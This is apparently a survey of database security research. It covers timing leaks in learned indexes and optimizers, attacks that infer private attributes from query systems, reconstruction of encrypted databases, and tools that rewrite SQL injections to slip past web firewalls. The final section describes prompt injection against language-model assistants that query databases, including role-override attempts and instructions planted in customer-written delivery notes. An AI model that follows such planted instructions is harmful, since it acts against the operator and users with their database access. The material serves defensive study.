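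Suppose a customer runs a query and Bao picks a nested loop that takes a minute. At the next retraining, the network learns that this plan is slow, and Bao switches to a hash join that takes ten seconds. An attacker who then sends the same query and gets an answer in ten seconds has some evidence that somebody ran it before. A conventional database can leak similar information briefly, because recently fetched rows are still in memory, but Bao can keep using the faster plan until the old query drops out of its training data.

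The attacker can make two kinds of error. A similar query may have changed the network in the same way, so the attacker suspects a query that nobody ran. And if Bao's first choice was already good, running the query changes nothing, and the attacker misses it. Precision is the share of the queries the attacker names that were actually run, and recall is the share of the queries actually run that the attacker names. If customers ran 50 of the queries on an attacker's list and the attacker names 5 of them and no others, precision is 100% but recall is 10%.

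Schuster and colleagues simulated the attack with 167 target queries and training batches of 100. Response times leaked which targets Bao had trained on, but recall was low when the attacker required high precision. The attack therefore suits someone who wants to confirm a few suspicions, such as whether a competitor has been searching for a particular supplier, and can accept missing most of the rest. The attacker also has to guess the whole query in advance, and each test is a query that Bao may train on, which makes later tests harder to interpret.

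### Timing a shared PGM-index

The attack on the PGM-index targets stored keys rather than queries. For example, two shops might keep their customer numbers in one index. The attacker runs the first shop and can look up only its numbers, but wants to learn how the second shop's numbers are distributed. If those numbers form irregular clusters, the index needs more line segments than it would for evenly spaced numbers, and perhaps another layer of segments above them. Every search then takes slightly longer, including the attacker's searches for the first shop's numbers.

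Schuster and colleagues compared two distributions of the other user's keys and found a measurable difference in lookup time. They found no such difference with a B-tree rebuilt on the same keys. The shape of a freshly built B-tree depends on the number of keys, not their values, so the comparison indicates that the leak comes from the learned design.

Telling two distributions apart is much easier than reading individual keys, but the attacker needs some idea of the candidate distributions and would probably have to build test indexes to learn how each affects the timing. A program on the same machine has a far better chance of succeeding than a visitor to a website, because a PGM-index lookup takes about a microsecond, while a message between two machines often takes hundreds or thousands of times longer, and the delay varies.

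### Timing leaks without a model

Even without a learned component, a database can leak much more than this. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) recovers whole hidden records from PostgreSQL by timing queries.

Their attack targets row-level security, a feature that lets several customers share a table while each sees only certain rows. The safe way to enforce it is to check the user's permission for each row before applying the user's search condition. This often prevents the database from using an index, so it has to read the entire table. To save time, PostgreSQL runs simple comparisons, such as "equals" or "less than", through the index first and removes the forbidden rows afterwards. Removing them takes time, so a query that matches only hidden rows takes slightly longer than one that matches nothing, although both return an empty result.

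Dar and colleagues had already used this difference to test whether a hidden row contained a particular value. They ran the query ten times, kept the shortest time, and compared it with the times for a query known to match no rows and a query known to match one row. But guessing values one at a time is impractical for a column with millions of possible values.

Espiritu and Cash ask about ranges instead. Suppose a hidden customer number is between 1 and 1,000,000. The attacker tests the lower half first. A slow query means the number is there, and a fast one means it is in the upper half. Each test halves the range, so 20 tests are enough to find the number. Repeating each test ten times brings the total to about 200 queries. After listing the values in each column this way, the attacker combines conditions to find which values belong to the same row.

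The attacker needs to know the table's structure and the rough limits of each column, but nothing about its contents. Analysts with their own database accounts can usually send range queries. On a website, the attack works only on columns that visitors can search by range.

Search engines can also leak private data through their relevance scores, without any timing. Espiritu and Cash found that the widely used search engines Elasticsearch and OpenSearch rank documents using statistics from the whole collection, including documents the user isn't allowed to see. They recovered words from hidden documents, and in some cases approximate passages of text, by studying the scores of permitted ones.

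Learned components such as Bao and the PGM-index add new leaks, but replacing them with conventional ones would not make a shared database private. The conventional leak in PostgreSQL exposes far more than either of theirs.

### Two counts and one person

Many organisations, including statistics offices, health services and advertising companies, use query-based systems to avoid showing individual rows of a private dataset. These systems answer aggregate questions instead, such as how many people in a district have a high income. But exact totals can still reveal facts about individuals, and researchers have known how to extract those facts since the 1970s.

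Suppose a statistics office lets researchers count people in a survey but withholds any count below five. An attacker wants to know whether a neighbour has a high income, and knows that the neighbour is the only 73-year-old from the district in the survey. Two questions are enough:

| Question | Answer if the neighbour has a high income | Answer if not |
|---|---|---|
| How many people in the district have a high income? | 41 | 40 |
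| How many people in the district who are not 73 have a high income? | 40 | 40 |

Suppose an attacker asks a database how many people in a large group have a high income, then repeats the query with a neighbour excluded. If the answers differ by one, the neighbour has a high income. In this attack, called attribute inference, the attacker uses known facts about a person to work out another. Withholding small counts does not stop it, because both counts are large.

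The usual defense is to add random noise to the answers. If the noise changed every time, an attacker could repeat each question a hundred times and average the answers, which would shrink the noise tenfold. Many systems therefore give the same answer whenever someone repeats a question. TableBuilder, the Australian Bureau of Statistics' system for census data, adds the same noise whenever a question selects the same group of people. *QuerySnout* (Creţu, Cully and Houssiau, 2022) tested a version in which the noise is a whole number from −2 to 2.

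This rule creates another leak. If the neighbour does not have a high income, both questions select the same 40 people, so they get the same noise and the same answer. If the neighbour does have a high income, the groups differ and each gets its own noise. The answers then match only if the second noise value is one higher than the first, which happens in 4 of the 25 combinations, or 16% of the time. An attacker who guesses "no high income" when the answers match and "high income" when they differ is always right about people without a high income and right 84% of the time about people with one. If both cases are equally likely, the attacker is right 92% of the time.

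Diffix, a commercial system from the startup Aircloak, uses a more elaborate scheme that adds two random amounts for each condition in a question. One depends only on the condition, and the other also depends on the people selected. When the attacker subtracts one answer from the other, most of the noise cancels if the two groups are the same, leaving a variance of 2. If the neighbour belongs to only one of the groups, much less cancels, and with five known characteristics the variance is 12. A difference of 5 between the answers is about a hundred times as likely in the second case as in the first, so the noise itself helps the attacker work out whether the neighbour belongs to only one group.

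### Letting a program find the questions

Experts found these weaknesses by studying each system closely, which can take months. QuerySnout automates this work. The attacker needs a copy of the system's software and the target's known characteristics, but doesn't need to understand how the protection works.

QuerySnout first creates thousands of practice datasets that resemble the private one. In each, a coin toss decides the target's secret value. QuerySnout protects each dataset with a separate copy of the system and sends every copy the same 100 questions. It then trains a simple classifier to predict the secret value from the 100 answers. The classifier's accuracy is the score for that set of questions.

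The next task is to find a set of questions with a high score. Creţu and colleagues limited the search to counting questions with at most one condition on each of six attributes: the target's five known characteristics and the secret value. A question can require an attribute to match, require it not to match, or ignore it, which gives 3⁶ = 729 possible questions. But there are about 10¹³¹ ways to choose 100 of them, allowing repeats, which is too many to try.

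QuerySnout uses an evolutionary search that starts with 100 random sets of questions. In each of up to 200 rounds, it scores all the sets, keeps the best, and makes slightly altered copies of the more successful ones. One kind of alteration copies a question and changes a condition in the copy, which quickly produces pairs like the two questions about the neighbour. Removing this alteration hurt the search more than removing any other. The attacker sends questions to the real system only at the end.

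Creţu and colleagues tested two kinds of attacker. The first has a separate dataset similar to the private one. The second knows the entire private dataset except the target's secret value, an unrealistic assumption but useful for measuring the worst case. Since the secret values were random, guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the range of average accuracies over three datasets, two from the US census and one about insurance customers.

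| System | Best earlier attack, similar data | QuerySnout, similar data | QuerySnout, all but one value known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffix | 73.0–76.9% | 77.8–80.1% | 88.3–91.6% |
| TableBuilder | 56.9–78.1% | 84.5–85.5% | 96.6–98.8% |

The first attacker, who has only similar data, does worse than the 92% calculated above. That calculation assumes a pair of questions that the system will answer and that is certain to isolate the target, and this attacker has to guess which pairs meet these conditions. The second attacker can check which pairs meet them, and can combine several pairs to exceed 92%.

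QuerySnout outperformed earlier attacks by the widest margin on the insurance data, where each dataset had only 1,000 people and the system withheld more answers. The earlier attacks often failed there, while QuerySnout's automated search found questions the system would answer. The search exploited a known kind of weakness, with pairs of overlapping questions accounting for at least 97% of its accuracy.

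These tests used the researchers' own implementations, and the one for TableBuilder covers only part of the real system. All the targets were people whose known characteristics made them unique in the dataset. Someone whose known characteristics matched those of ten others would be harder to single out.

### A faster search

QuerySnout takes hours to attack one person because it scores 100 sets of questions in every round. *QueryCheetah* (Stevanoski, Cretu and de Montjoye, 2024) keeps only one set. At each step, it removes the question the classifier gives the least weight, replaces it with a random one, and retrains the classifier. It needs about 25 times as many steps as QuerySnout, but each step is 450 times faster, so the search is 18 times faster overall.

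QueryCheetah also finds slightly better attacks. Against Diffix, its average accuracy with similar data was between 80.3% and 82.8%, about 2.5 percentage points higher than QuerySnout's. On one of the census datasets, about 71 of QueryCheetah's 100 questions were of the overlapping type, compared with 29 of QuerySnout's.

The extra speed let Stevanoski and colleagues attack every unique person in their test data, and accuracy varied between people by tens of percentage points. An operator who tests a small sample may therefore miss the people at greatest risk. An adapted version of the method inferred whether a person was in the dataset with 74% to 79% accuracy. This would matter for a register of patients with a particular disease, where being listed reveals a diagnosis.

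Aircloak had added defences to Diffix in response to earlier attacks. One forbids questions that exclude people with a rare value, such as "not 73" where few people are 73. Stevanoski and colleagues first tested these defences against the attacks that QueryCheetah had found on Diffix without them, then ran a new search that took the defences into account. In the results below, the attacker could also use ranges and lists of values.

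| Test | Census data (Adult) | Insurance data |
|---|---|---|
| No added defences | 80.9% | 85.4% |
| Added defences, old attack | 72.2% | 82.5% |
| Added defences, new search | 75.8% | 84.1% |

The defences made little difference on the insurance data in either test, but on the census data the new search recovered more than a third of the lost accuracy. An operator who tests a defence only against attacks designed for the undefended system will therefore tend to overestimate the protection.

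The latest version of Diffix forbids questions with conditions, which blocks all known attribute inference attacks. According to Stevanoski and colleagues, the ban also drastically reduces the system's usefulness. A researcher can no longer ask, for example, how many people in one district have a high income.

### Differential privacy and query limits

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn from any attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. A system satisfies it with parameter ε if changing one person's data makes any possible set of answers at most e^ε times more or less likely. When ε is 1, this factor is about 2.7. When ε is 10, it is about 22,000, which is hardly a restriction.

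For a secret value that is equally likely to be yes or no, the definition implies that no attacker can guess correctly more often than

e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

The standard way to protect a count is to add Laplace noise, random noise that is usually small but has no upper limit, with a standard deviation of √2/ε. The best attack on this system is simple. The attacker asks how many people have all the target's known characteristics and the secret value, for which the true answer is 0 or 1, and guesses 1 if the noisy answer is above one half. This is correct with probability

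1 − ½ × e^(−ε/2),

or about 70% when ε is 1. The table compares these limits with Creţu and colleagues' results for the attacker with similar data.

| ε | Standard deviation of noise on one count | Limit for any attack | Simple attack, measured | QuerySnout, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 73% | 69–70% | 63–64% |
| 5 | 0.28 | 99.3% | about 96% | 94–95% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 99.995% | 99.6–99.7% | about 99% |

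QuerySnout did worse than the simple attack when ε was 1, because the noise made it hard to tell good questions from bad ones during the search. A failed automated attack is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe. The more important result for an operator is that ε = 5 gives this target almost no protection, even though the system satisfies the definition of differential privacy.

A smaller ε makes answers less accurate. The parameter is a budget for all the questions together, so an analyst who divides ε = 1 evenly among 100 counts gets noise with a standard deviation of about 141 on each. That hardly matters for a count of 100,000, but it makes a count of 40 meaningless. Accuracy therefore suffers most for small groups, which are often the ones researchers most want to study.

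Some operators relax the budget. Stevanoski and colleagues report that Amazon's data clean room, a service for analysing data jointly with other companies, and LinkedIn's Audience Engagements both reset it every month. If a person's data stay the same, a monthly budget of 1 adds up to 12 over a year. They also note that Google Maps used a weaker guarantee, which protects single events rather than everything a person has done.

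Limiting the number of questions is simpler but helps only modestly. QuerySnout's accuracy against Diffix fell from about 78% with 100 questions to about 69% with 10. A limit low enough to stop the attack would also stop most research, and an attacker with several accounts could get around it. Logging questions may help more, because a run of near-identical questions about one unusual combination of characteristics looks suspicious, though an honest analyst refining a question can produce the same pattern.

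### Reconstructing an encrypted database

A company that does not trust its hosting provider can encrypt its database before uploading it. The attacker, who is then the provider or someone who has broken into its server, cannot read the queries or the records. But the server still has to find the right records. Minaud (2019) notes in *A Review of Database Reconstruction* that fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, is infeasible at this scale, so practical systems accept some leakage. They commonly leak the access pattern, meaning which encrypted records each query returns.

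*Learning to Reconstruct* (Grubbs, Lacharité and colleagues, 2019) uses statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how many examples a learner needs, to work out how much an access pattern reveals. Most of its attacks target range queries, such as a search for everyone aged between 30 and 45.

Suppose the values run from 1 to N and users pick ranges at random, with every range equally likely. A record with value k is returned whenever the range starts at or below k and ends at or above it, so the chance is

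p(k) = 2k(N + 1 − k) / (N(N + 1)).

With N = 100, the chance that a random range includes a given value is 18% for 10, 38% for 25 and 50% for 50. If an encrypted record appears in 18% of the results, the server can infer that its value is about 10 or, since the formula is symmetric, about 91. The server can sort the records into two sides by checking which ones appear together, but it cannot tell which side is lower. The attack also skips values near the two ends, because few random ranges include them.

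The server must watch many queries because the curve is almost flat near the middle. The values 45 and 50 differ by only 0.6 percentage points in how often they appear, so the server has to measure the frequencies very precisely. To locate a value to within a fraction ε of the range (here ε is an error, not a privacy budget), the server must measure the value's frequency to within about ε², which takes a number of queries proportional to 1/ε⁴.

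The measured frequencies have to be accurate for all values at the same time. A simple proof would add up the chance of error for each possible value, and the number of queries needed would grow with N. Learning theory avoids this by counting how many different patterns the values can produce. As k moves from 1 to N, the set of ranges that contain k changes only where a range begins or ends. Three ranges can therefore produce at most six different sets, although they have eight possible subsets, while two ranges can produce all four of theirs. The largest number of ranges for which every subset can occur is called the VC dimension, and here it is two, however large N is. A theorem by Vapnik and Chervonenkis uses the VC dimension to bound the number of observations needed to measure all the frequencies at once. The result is about (1/ε⁴) × log(1/ε) queries, regardless of N.

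Grubbs and colleagues then found an attack that needs fewer queries, ApproxValue. It picks a record whose value seems to be about a quarter of the way along the range and counts how often each other record is returned with it. This frequency changes at a steady rate as the other record's value changes, with no flat region in the middle. The table compares the attacks with an earlier one by Kellaris and colleagues, which recovers exact values.

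| Attack | What it recovers | Queries needed grow with | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kellaris and colleagues | Exact values | N⁴ log N | Uniformly random ranges |
| Generalised version | Values to within εN | (1/ε⁴) log(1/ε) | Uniformly random ranges |
| ApproxValue | Values to within εN | (1/ε²) log(1/ε) | Uniformly random ranges, and a record near one quarter or three quarters of the range |
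| ApproxOrder | The order of records more than εN apart | (1/ε) log(1/ε) | Runs on any queries; the growth rate assumes random ranges and some suitably placed records |

Kellaris and colleagues' attack would need about 10²⁶ queries with a million possible values. In experiments on synthetic data, ApproxValue estimated almost every record's value to within 5% of the range after 500 queries.

Real users do not choose ranges at random. The owner of the online shop probably looks at last week's orders far more often than at those from a random period three years ago. Grubbs and colleagues accept this objection and treat the attacks that depend on random ranges as warnings about what is possible in principle.

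ApproxOrder avoids the problem by ignoring frequencies. If one query returns records A and B and another returns B and C, then B must lie between A and C. Each further query rules out more arrangements, and a structure called a PQ-tree tracks those that remain. In a test with a million possible values, 500 queries were enough to order records whose values differed by at least 2% of the range.

An attacker who also has similar data, such as public salary statistics, can turn the order into approximate values. A record halfway up the order probably has a value close to the median of the similar data. In tests on real data, Grubbs and colleagues recovered the first two digits of most US ZIP codes after 50 queries, and most public-sector salaries to within $10,000 after 100. These results are the most worrying for a real company because such statistics are often easy to obtain.

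Knowing some of the queries helps the attacker further. The attacker can treat each known query as a labelled example in machine learning, where the label is whether a particular record came back, and look for a value for that record that fits all the labels. Grubbs and colleagues used standard results about learning from examples to work out how many queries the attacker needs.

Hiding which records a query returns would not be enough, because the number of records can also expose the data. In *Pump Up the Volume*, Grubbs, Lacharite and colleagues (2018) reconstructed databases from the number of records each range query returned, without assumptions about the distribution of the data or queries. *Attack of the week* (2019), a blog post about their work, suggests that the designers of such systems may be attempting something impossible. In *ALERT*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used machine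 learning to estimate the risk to databases that support encrypted queries, which could help an operator decide how much leakage to accept.

### Hiding times and access patterns

The direct defence against timing attacks is to make every answer take the same time. If a shop's queries take between 10 milliseconds and 2 seconds, all of them must take 2 seconds. The database can do other work while it waits, but users no longer notice a faster index or optimizer. A compromise is to round times up to the next half second. An answer can then arrive at only four times, so its timing carries at most two bits of information. However, a small delay could still be revealed if it pushes a query past one of these times.

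For row-level security, PostgreSQL can check permissions before it applies the search condition. When it does, it often has to read the whole table, which takes longer as the table grows.

Giving each customer a separate model would stop Bao from carrying information between customers, and separate indexes would do the same for the PGM-index. But each model would have fewer queries to learn from, and many small indexes are more work to maintain than a single large one. Training an optimizer with differential privacy is also possible, since its predictions do not have to be exact. Differential privacy suits a PGM-index less well, because the index's line segments must fit the real keys to within the tolerance.

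Encrypted databases can hide access patterns with oblivious memory techniques, which keep moving and re-encrypting records so that anyone watching the server cannot tell which ones a query used. Every query then has to read and write many records besides those it needs. Hiding the number of results as well requires padding each answer with dummy records. If the largest possible answer contains 10,000 orders, a search that matches one order must also return 10,000 records to hide the size of its answer completely.

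## Automated rewriting of SQL injections to test request filters

A web application firewall (WAF) usually returns an error page when it blocks a request, so a tester can easily tell whether a request was blocked. To test a WAF, researchers take an SQL injection that it blocks, have a program rewrite the injection without changing its effect, and see which versions get through.

### How a filter scores a request

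ModSecurity adds 2 to 5 points to a request's score for each rule it matches, depending on the rule's severity. With a threshold of 5, a single match blocks the request only if the rule has the highest severity. Operators also choose one of four "paranoia levels". Each level adds rules to the one below, which tends to catch more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

*ModSec-Learn* replaces these scores with learned weights, which can be negative if a rule mostly matches harmless traffic. Other learned filters analyze the request text directly. Some count its keywords, operators and values, while a filter called SQLiGoT records which of these appear near each other. WAF-Brain, a neural network, examines short runs of characters. Many learned filters assign each request a confidence between 0 and 1 that it is an attack, and block it if that confidence is above a threshold. Raising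 the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the corresponding false-alarm rate.

### Many strings with one meaning

A database parses the text of a command into a tree of operations before running it, and many different texts lead to the same result. In the shop's table, for example, `total > 50` and `50 < total` select the same orders. A filter that searches the text for patterns may therefore catch one version of an attack and miss another that has the same effect. The filter also receives only the visitor's part of the command, and different database products accept slightly different SQL.

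A similar gap can arise before any SQL is involved, because the filter and the application may interpret the same web request differently. *WAFFLED* (2025) exploits these differences to bypass filters. It also proposes a tool that first converts requests to a standard form, which could in theory prevent every bypass in the study.

Programs usually search by trial and error for a version of a blocked injection that passes the filter. They generate several variants, submit them, and continue from the most promising. This is fairly easy if the filter returns a confidence score, since the score shows which variants are closer to passing. If the filter only blocks or passes requests, most variants get the same response, which gives little basis for choosing among them.

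### Following the filter's confidence

*WAF-A-MoLE* (Demetrio, Valenza and colleagues, 2020) tested nine learned filters: WAF-Brain, four that count parts of the text, and four versions of SQLiGoT. Its program repeatedly rewrites the variant with the lowest confidence score and keeps the result only if the score falls further. When rewrites stop lowering the score, it goes back to an older variant. All the tests began with the same injection, which every filter had identified as an attack with 100% confidence.

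The guided search got past all nine filters. For comparison, the team also rewrote the injection at random 100 times against each filter and took the best result. Random rewriting worked poorly against SQLiGoT, so the confidence score helped the attacker there.

The study used only one starting injection, so it does not provide a general success rate. The filters were also easier targets than a well-trained product might be. Their maintainers did not share training data, so the team generated its own harmless queries from a small grammar. For the filters that count parts of the text, 20,000 of these queries reduced to only 768 examples. One of those filters was right about 50% of the time on a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless queries, which is no better than chance.

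### Commercial firewalls that only block or pass

*AdvSQLi* (Qu, Ling and colleagues, 2024) reports a more serious problem with WAF-A-MoLE. After four rounds of rewriting, half of its variants no longer worked as injections, so they were not successful attacks even if they passed the filter.

AdvSQLi parses an SQL injection into a tree and replaces parts of the tree with equivalents from a hand-written grammar. Qu and colleagues ran about 10,000 variants on six deliberately vulnerable web services, and all had the same effect as the originals.

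Since commercial firewalls do not reveal a confidence score, AdvSQLi uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in the Go program AlphaGo. Each replacement is like a move in a game. The program finishes the game with random moves, sees whether it won, and credits the result to the earlier moves. It then explores the branch with the highest value of

Q/n + c × √(2 ln N / n),

where Q is the branch's total reward, n is how often the program has tried it, N is how often it has tried the parent, and c is a constant. The first term favours branches that have worked, and the second favours branches with few attempts. Suppose c is 1 and the program has tried two branches 12 times in total. A branch that won 4 of 10 games gets 1.10, while one that lost both of its games gets 1.58, so the program gives the second branch another chance.

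Qu and colleagues first attacked two kinds of neural network that they had trained, with thresholds set for a 1% false alarm rate. AdvSQLi succeeded with 24% to 79% of the attacks, depending on the network and dataset, compared with 9% to 37% for WAF-A-MoLE. They then placed six commercial firewall services and ModSecurity, one at a time, in front of a deliberately vulnerable application. Success rates ranged from 9.55% to 99.73%, depending on the product, the set of attacks and how the request carried its data.

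These rates evidently count only attacks that the firewall blocked at first, since some are lower than the share of attacks that passed without rewriting. In one setup, 63% of the original attacks passed and rewriting got 49% of the rest through, so about 81% passed in total.

Choosing replacements at random often worked almost as well as the tree search. Against one weak configuration, random choice succeeded 96% of the time and the search 99.7%. Against the strongest configuration, the search roughly doubled the success rate, from about 5% to 10%. Success against weak filters therefore probably comes mostly from the large number of working equivalents, while the search matters more against strong filters.

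Qu and colleagues reported the flaws to the vendors. By the time of publication, three had mitigated them and four were still working on fixes. The success rates therefore reflect older rules and don't show how well these products work in 2026. The commercial results also lack false-alarm rates, so a product that resisted the attack may have blocked more requests of every kind, including legitimate ones.

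### Training a filter on rewritten attacks

Adversarial training adds rewritten attacks, labelled as attacks, to a filter's training examples. *ModSec-AdvLearn*, first posted in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025, applies this to a filter that uses ModSecurity's 62 SQL injection rules. In one experiment, the training data contained 10,000 harmless queries and 10,000 attacks, and WAF-A-MoLE rewrote half of the attacks to evade the filter. For the test, WAF-A-MoLE rewrote 2,000 other attacks separately against each filter, making up to 2,000 attempts per attack.

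The table shows the share of attacks that each filter caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests. The learned filter here is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. The second dataset uses harmless requests based on real traffic.

| Filter | Generated queries, original attacks | Generated queries, rewritten attacks | Real-traffic dataset, original attacks | Real-traffic dataset, rewritten attacks |
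|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModSecurity, best standard level | 66.8% | 45.9% | 92.8% | 59.5% |
| Learned filter before adversarial training | 87.0% | 64.3% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| Learned filter after adversarial training | 87.2% | 84.9% | 99.7% | 95.1% |

The abstract reports an improvement in robustness of up to 85%, which is the relative increase from 45.9% to 84.9%, or 39 percentage points. About half of that gain came from learning to combine the rules, before any adversarial training. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a site that receives a million harmless requests a day would block 10,000 of them.

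Adversarial training helped because rewriting affects some rules more than others. In a simpler, linear version of the filter, WAF-A-MoLE's changes made more than a third of the rules match less often. Others were unaffected, and a few matched only after the rewriting. The retrained filter gave more weight to the rules that still matched.

*ModSec-AdvLearn* also tests a method that does not need rewritten attacks. In a linear filter, an attacker who can switch at most λ rules on or off can change the score by at most

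λ × max |wⱼ|,

where wⱼ is the weight of rule j. Keeping the largest weight small therefore limits the damage. With all the rules active, this filter caught 98.3% of rewritten attacks on the real-traffic dataset, but only 58.7% on the generated queries. Adding rewritten attacks to its training raised the second figure to 81.8%, so limiting the weights was not a reliable substitute.

The main weakness of these results is that WAF-A-MoLE produced both the training and test attacks. The filter may do worse against a tool that rewrites injections differently, such as AdvSQLi. If many of the rewritten attacks no longer worked, as Qu and colleagues found, the figures may also misstate how well the filter stops working ones.

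Qu and colleagues tried adversarial training on one of their neural networks, using 1,341 rewritten attacks. AdvSQLi's success rate fell from 26.5% to 18.4%, but the network's accuracy on ordinary requests also fell, from 99.9% to 96.1%. Cleaning up requests before checking them, for instance by standardising their capitalisation, reduced the success rate only to 25.2%.

*Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with Machine Learning for SQL Injection Detection* (Musoke, Badii and Ashlam, 2026) also uses adversarial training, but creates its examples with the fast gradient sign method, which slightly changes the numbers that represent a request inside the model. The changed numbers may not correspond to any real request, so resistance to these examples is weaker evidence that a filter will stop real attacks than resistance to working injections.

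### Language models as test generators

More recent tools use language models to write the test injections. *GenSQLi* (2025) does this and then creates firewall rules to block the injections.

In *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures*, Karakoc and Yilmaz (2026) compared seven generators by testing their injections on ten filters. The generators included the researchers' own version of GenSQLi and an imitation of a conventional testing tool. The table gives the lowest and highest pass rates among the generators.

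| Type of filter | Share of injections that passed |
|---|---|
| Two learned research prototypes | 38–92% |
| Two rule-based filters, lowest paranoia level | 0–16% |
| The same filters, second and third levels | 0–2.1% |
| Two commercial services | 0–50% |

The learned prototypes did much worse than the rule-based filters, although Karakoc and Yilmaz note that production-grade learned filters may do better. The study reports no false-alarm rates, so the strict rule settings may also have blocked many harmless requests.

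According to the abstract, the best generator has an average bypass rate of 22.7%. But this average covers ten filters and an eleventh test, which involves no filter and checks whether the injection runs on a MySQL database. Over the ten filters alone, that generator averages 18.6%, and another of the team's generators has the highest average, 20.6%. Only 28% of this other generator's injections ran on MySQL, compared with 64% for the generator ranked best in the abstract.

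Some of the bypasses were also harmless. Karakoc and Yilmaz examined 813 injections that had passed one rule-based filter and found that 11% were malformed and 29% were just conditions that are always true, which they did not consider a real threat.

Good starting examples mattered more than the language model. Without examples, GPT-4o averaged 12.9% over the eleven tests, while the imitation conventional tool averaged 15.0%. Eleven known injections from the GenSQLi paper averaged 28.9% without rewriting, and the best language-model system raised this to 35.8%. The study used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which are all well behind the leading models of late 2026, so these results may understate what language models can now do.

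### Current detection rates and false alarms

Recent tests of ModSecurity's public rules give quite different results, even at the same paranoia level. In *Protecting Web Applications using a Multimodal AI-based System* (2026), the lowest level caught 87.9% of 901 SQL injections from a commercial scanner, while the paper's own learned detector had a detection rate of 96.9%. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the same level on several kinds of web attack. The rules caught 113 of 117 working attacks (97%) but also flagged 15 of 75 harmless requests (20%). That false positive rate is far above the 1% in *ModSec-AdvLearn*, so the detection rates are not directly comparable.

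Sun and colleagues also asked four language models released in 2026 to judge the requests. The models caught 95% to 98% of the attacks but flagged 28% to 40% of the harmless requests. Better understanding may not be enough to fix these errors. When asked about each attack separately, all four models correctly explained four of the eight that at least one of them missed.

A filter can also learn what normal requests look like and block everything else. *WAPP* (2026) describes one such rule, which stopped all 13 attacks in a test but also blocked 28 of 43 legitimate usernames.

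### When there is no flaw behind the filter

An injection that gets past a filter does harm only if the application behind the filter is vulnerable. Qu and colleagues used a deliberately vulnerable application, and Karakoc and Yilmaz built one to check whether their injections ran. Both studies' success rates therefore measure how often a filter fails and don't show how often an attacker could break into a real database.

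Filters can't easily tell whether a request that looks like an attack could actually be exploited. Sun and colleagues included 57 such requests that could not be exploited in the test environment, and ModSecurity flagged 45 of them. A firewall's log of blocked attacks is poor evidence that an application was in danger.

Parameterized queries remove the flaw itself. The shop's application would send this command, with question marks in place of the customer number and the city:

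```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = ? AND city = ?;
```

The database parses the command while the gaps are still empty, which fixes its structure as a search for rows where one column equals the first value and another equals the second. If a visitor enters an injection as the city, however it has been rewritten, the database looks for orders delivered to a city with that name and finds none. The surname O'Reilly causes no trouble either, so this protection raises no false alarms.

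Placeholders can usually stand only for values, not for the names of tables or columns. If customers can choose which column to sort their orders by, the application should check their choice against a fixed list instead of pasting it into the command. A single query that pastes in a visitor's text can leave the database exposed, even if all the others use placeholders.

Demetrio and colleagues point out that finding and repairing every flaw in a complex system is rarely feasible, and that a firewall leaves the flaws in place. Until someone repairs a flaw, the filter may be the database's only protection, so its ability to block rewritten injections matters a great deal.

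## Prompt injection against language models that query databases

Parameterized queries offer little protection when a language model writes a new command for every question. Attackers can ask the model for a harmful command, or leave instructions in text that the model will later read, without having to get punctuation past a filter.

### Where instructions and data mix

In *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (2025), Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues studied assistants built with LangChain, a popular open-source framework for connecting language models to other software. Suppose the café's owner asks such an assistant how much the café spent in November.

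| Step | What happens | Outsiders' text that enters the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The framework joins the operator's instructions, a description of the tables and the owner's question into one prompt | The question |
| 2 | The model writes an SQL query | None |
| 3 | The framework runs the query through the application's database account | None |
| 4 | The framework adds the returned rows to the same prompt | Anything customers have written in those rows |
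| 5 | The model writes the answer | None |

LangChain's simpler assistants go through these steps once. Its agents can repeat steps 2 to 4, running several queries before they answer.

At steps 1 and 4, the model therefore receives outsiders' text together with the operator's instructions, and only its training inclines it to follow the instructions and just read the outsiders' text. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) says SQL injection is easier to prevent because a database's SQL parser is precisely defined, so developers can work out which characters to neutralise. They have no such rules for predicting how a model will respond to a sentence.

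Direct injection happens at step 1. A customer might ask the shop's assistant for everyone's orders, or tell it to delete a table. The operator can forbid this in the prompt, but the customer can try to override the rule, for instance by telling the model that it now has a different role.

Indirect injection enters at step 4. Suppose the shop lets customers attach a delivery note to each order, and an attacker writes one with instructions for the assistant instead of the courier. The note does nothing until an employee asks the assistant to summarise the week's delivery problems. The assistant then fetches the notes with a harmless query, and the attacker's instructions enter the prompt with the rest. If the model follows them, it acts with whatever access the employee's assistant has, even though the attacker never used the assistant.

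### Six commercial applications

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested six commercial applications in *On the Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models*, and the work continued into early 2023. They hid an ordinary SQL injection in a question where a name would normally go, and the text-to-SQL model often copied it unchanged into the SQL command.

Only one of the six, Baidu-UNIT, ran the SQL itself. This platform lets companies build chatbots that answer questions from an uploaded table. Its database was read-only, and it removed suspicious symbols from questions and hid certain results. But it did not clean the cells of the uploaded table, so the researchers put their injections there. They worked out the database's name, its account name and the software version by asking questions that returned every row if a guess was right and none if it was wrong. They also sent a query designed to repeat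 a trivial operation 10¹⁶ times, after which the server handling it appeared to stop working.

Baidu rated all the reported flaws as highly dangerous. But the attack required control of the table, so a company using the platform could carry it out, while a visitor to that company's chatbot normally couldn't. The researchers did not try to read other companies' data, and the database's name suggested that Baidu kept it in an isolated environment.

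The other five applications, including ChatGPT, returned SQL without running it. All five produced harmful commands, which Peng and colleagues ran on their own database. These tests are good evidence of what the models would write, but the risk to anyone's data depended on what users did with the SQL.

### From a test website to existing applications

Pedro and colleagues built a small job-market website with an assistant that used GPT-3.5. The assistant's database account could read and change everything. They assumed that the attacker doesn't know the code or the database tables, and starts by asking the assistant which tables exist. The table shows how often each attack worked in 20 runs.

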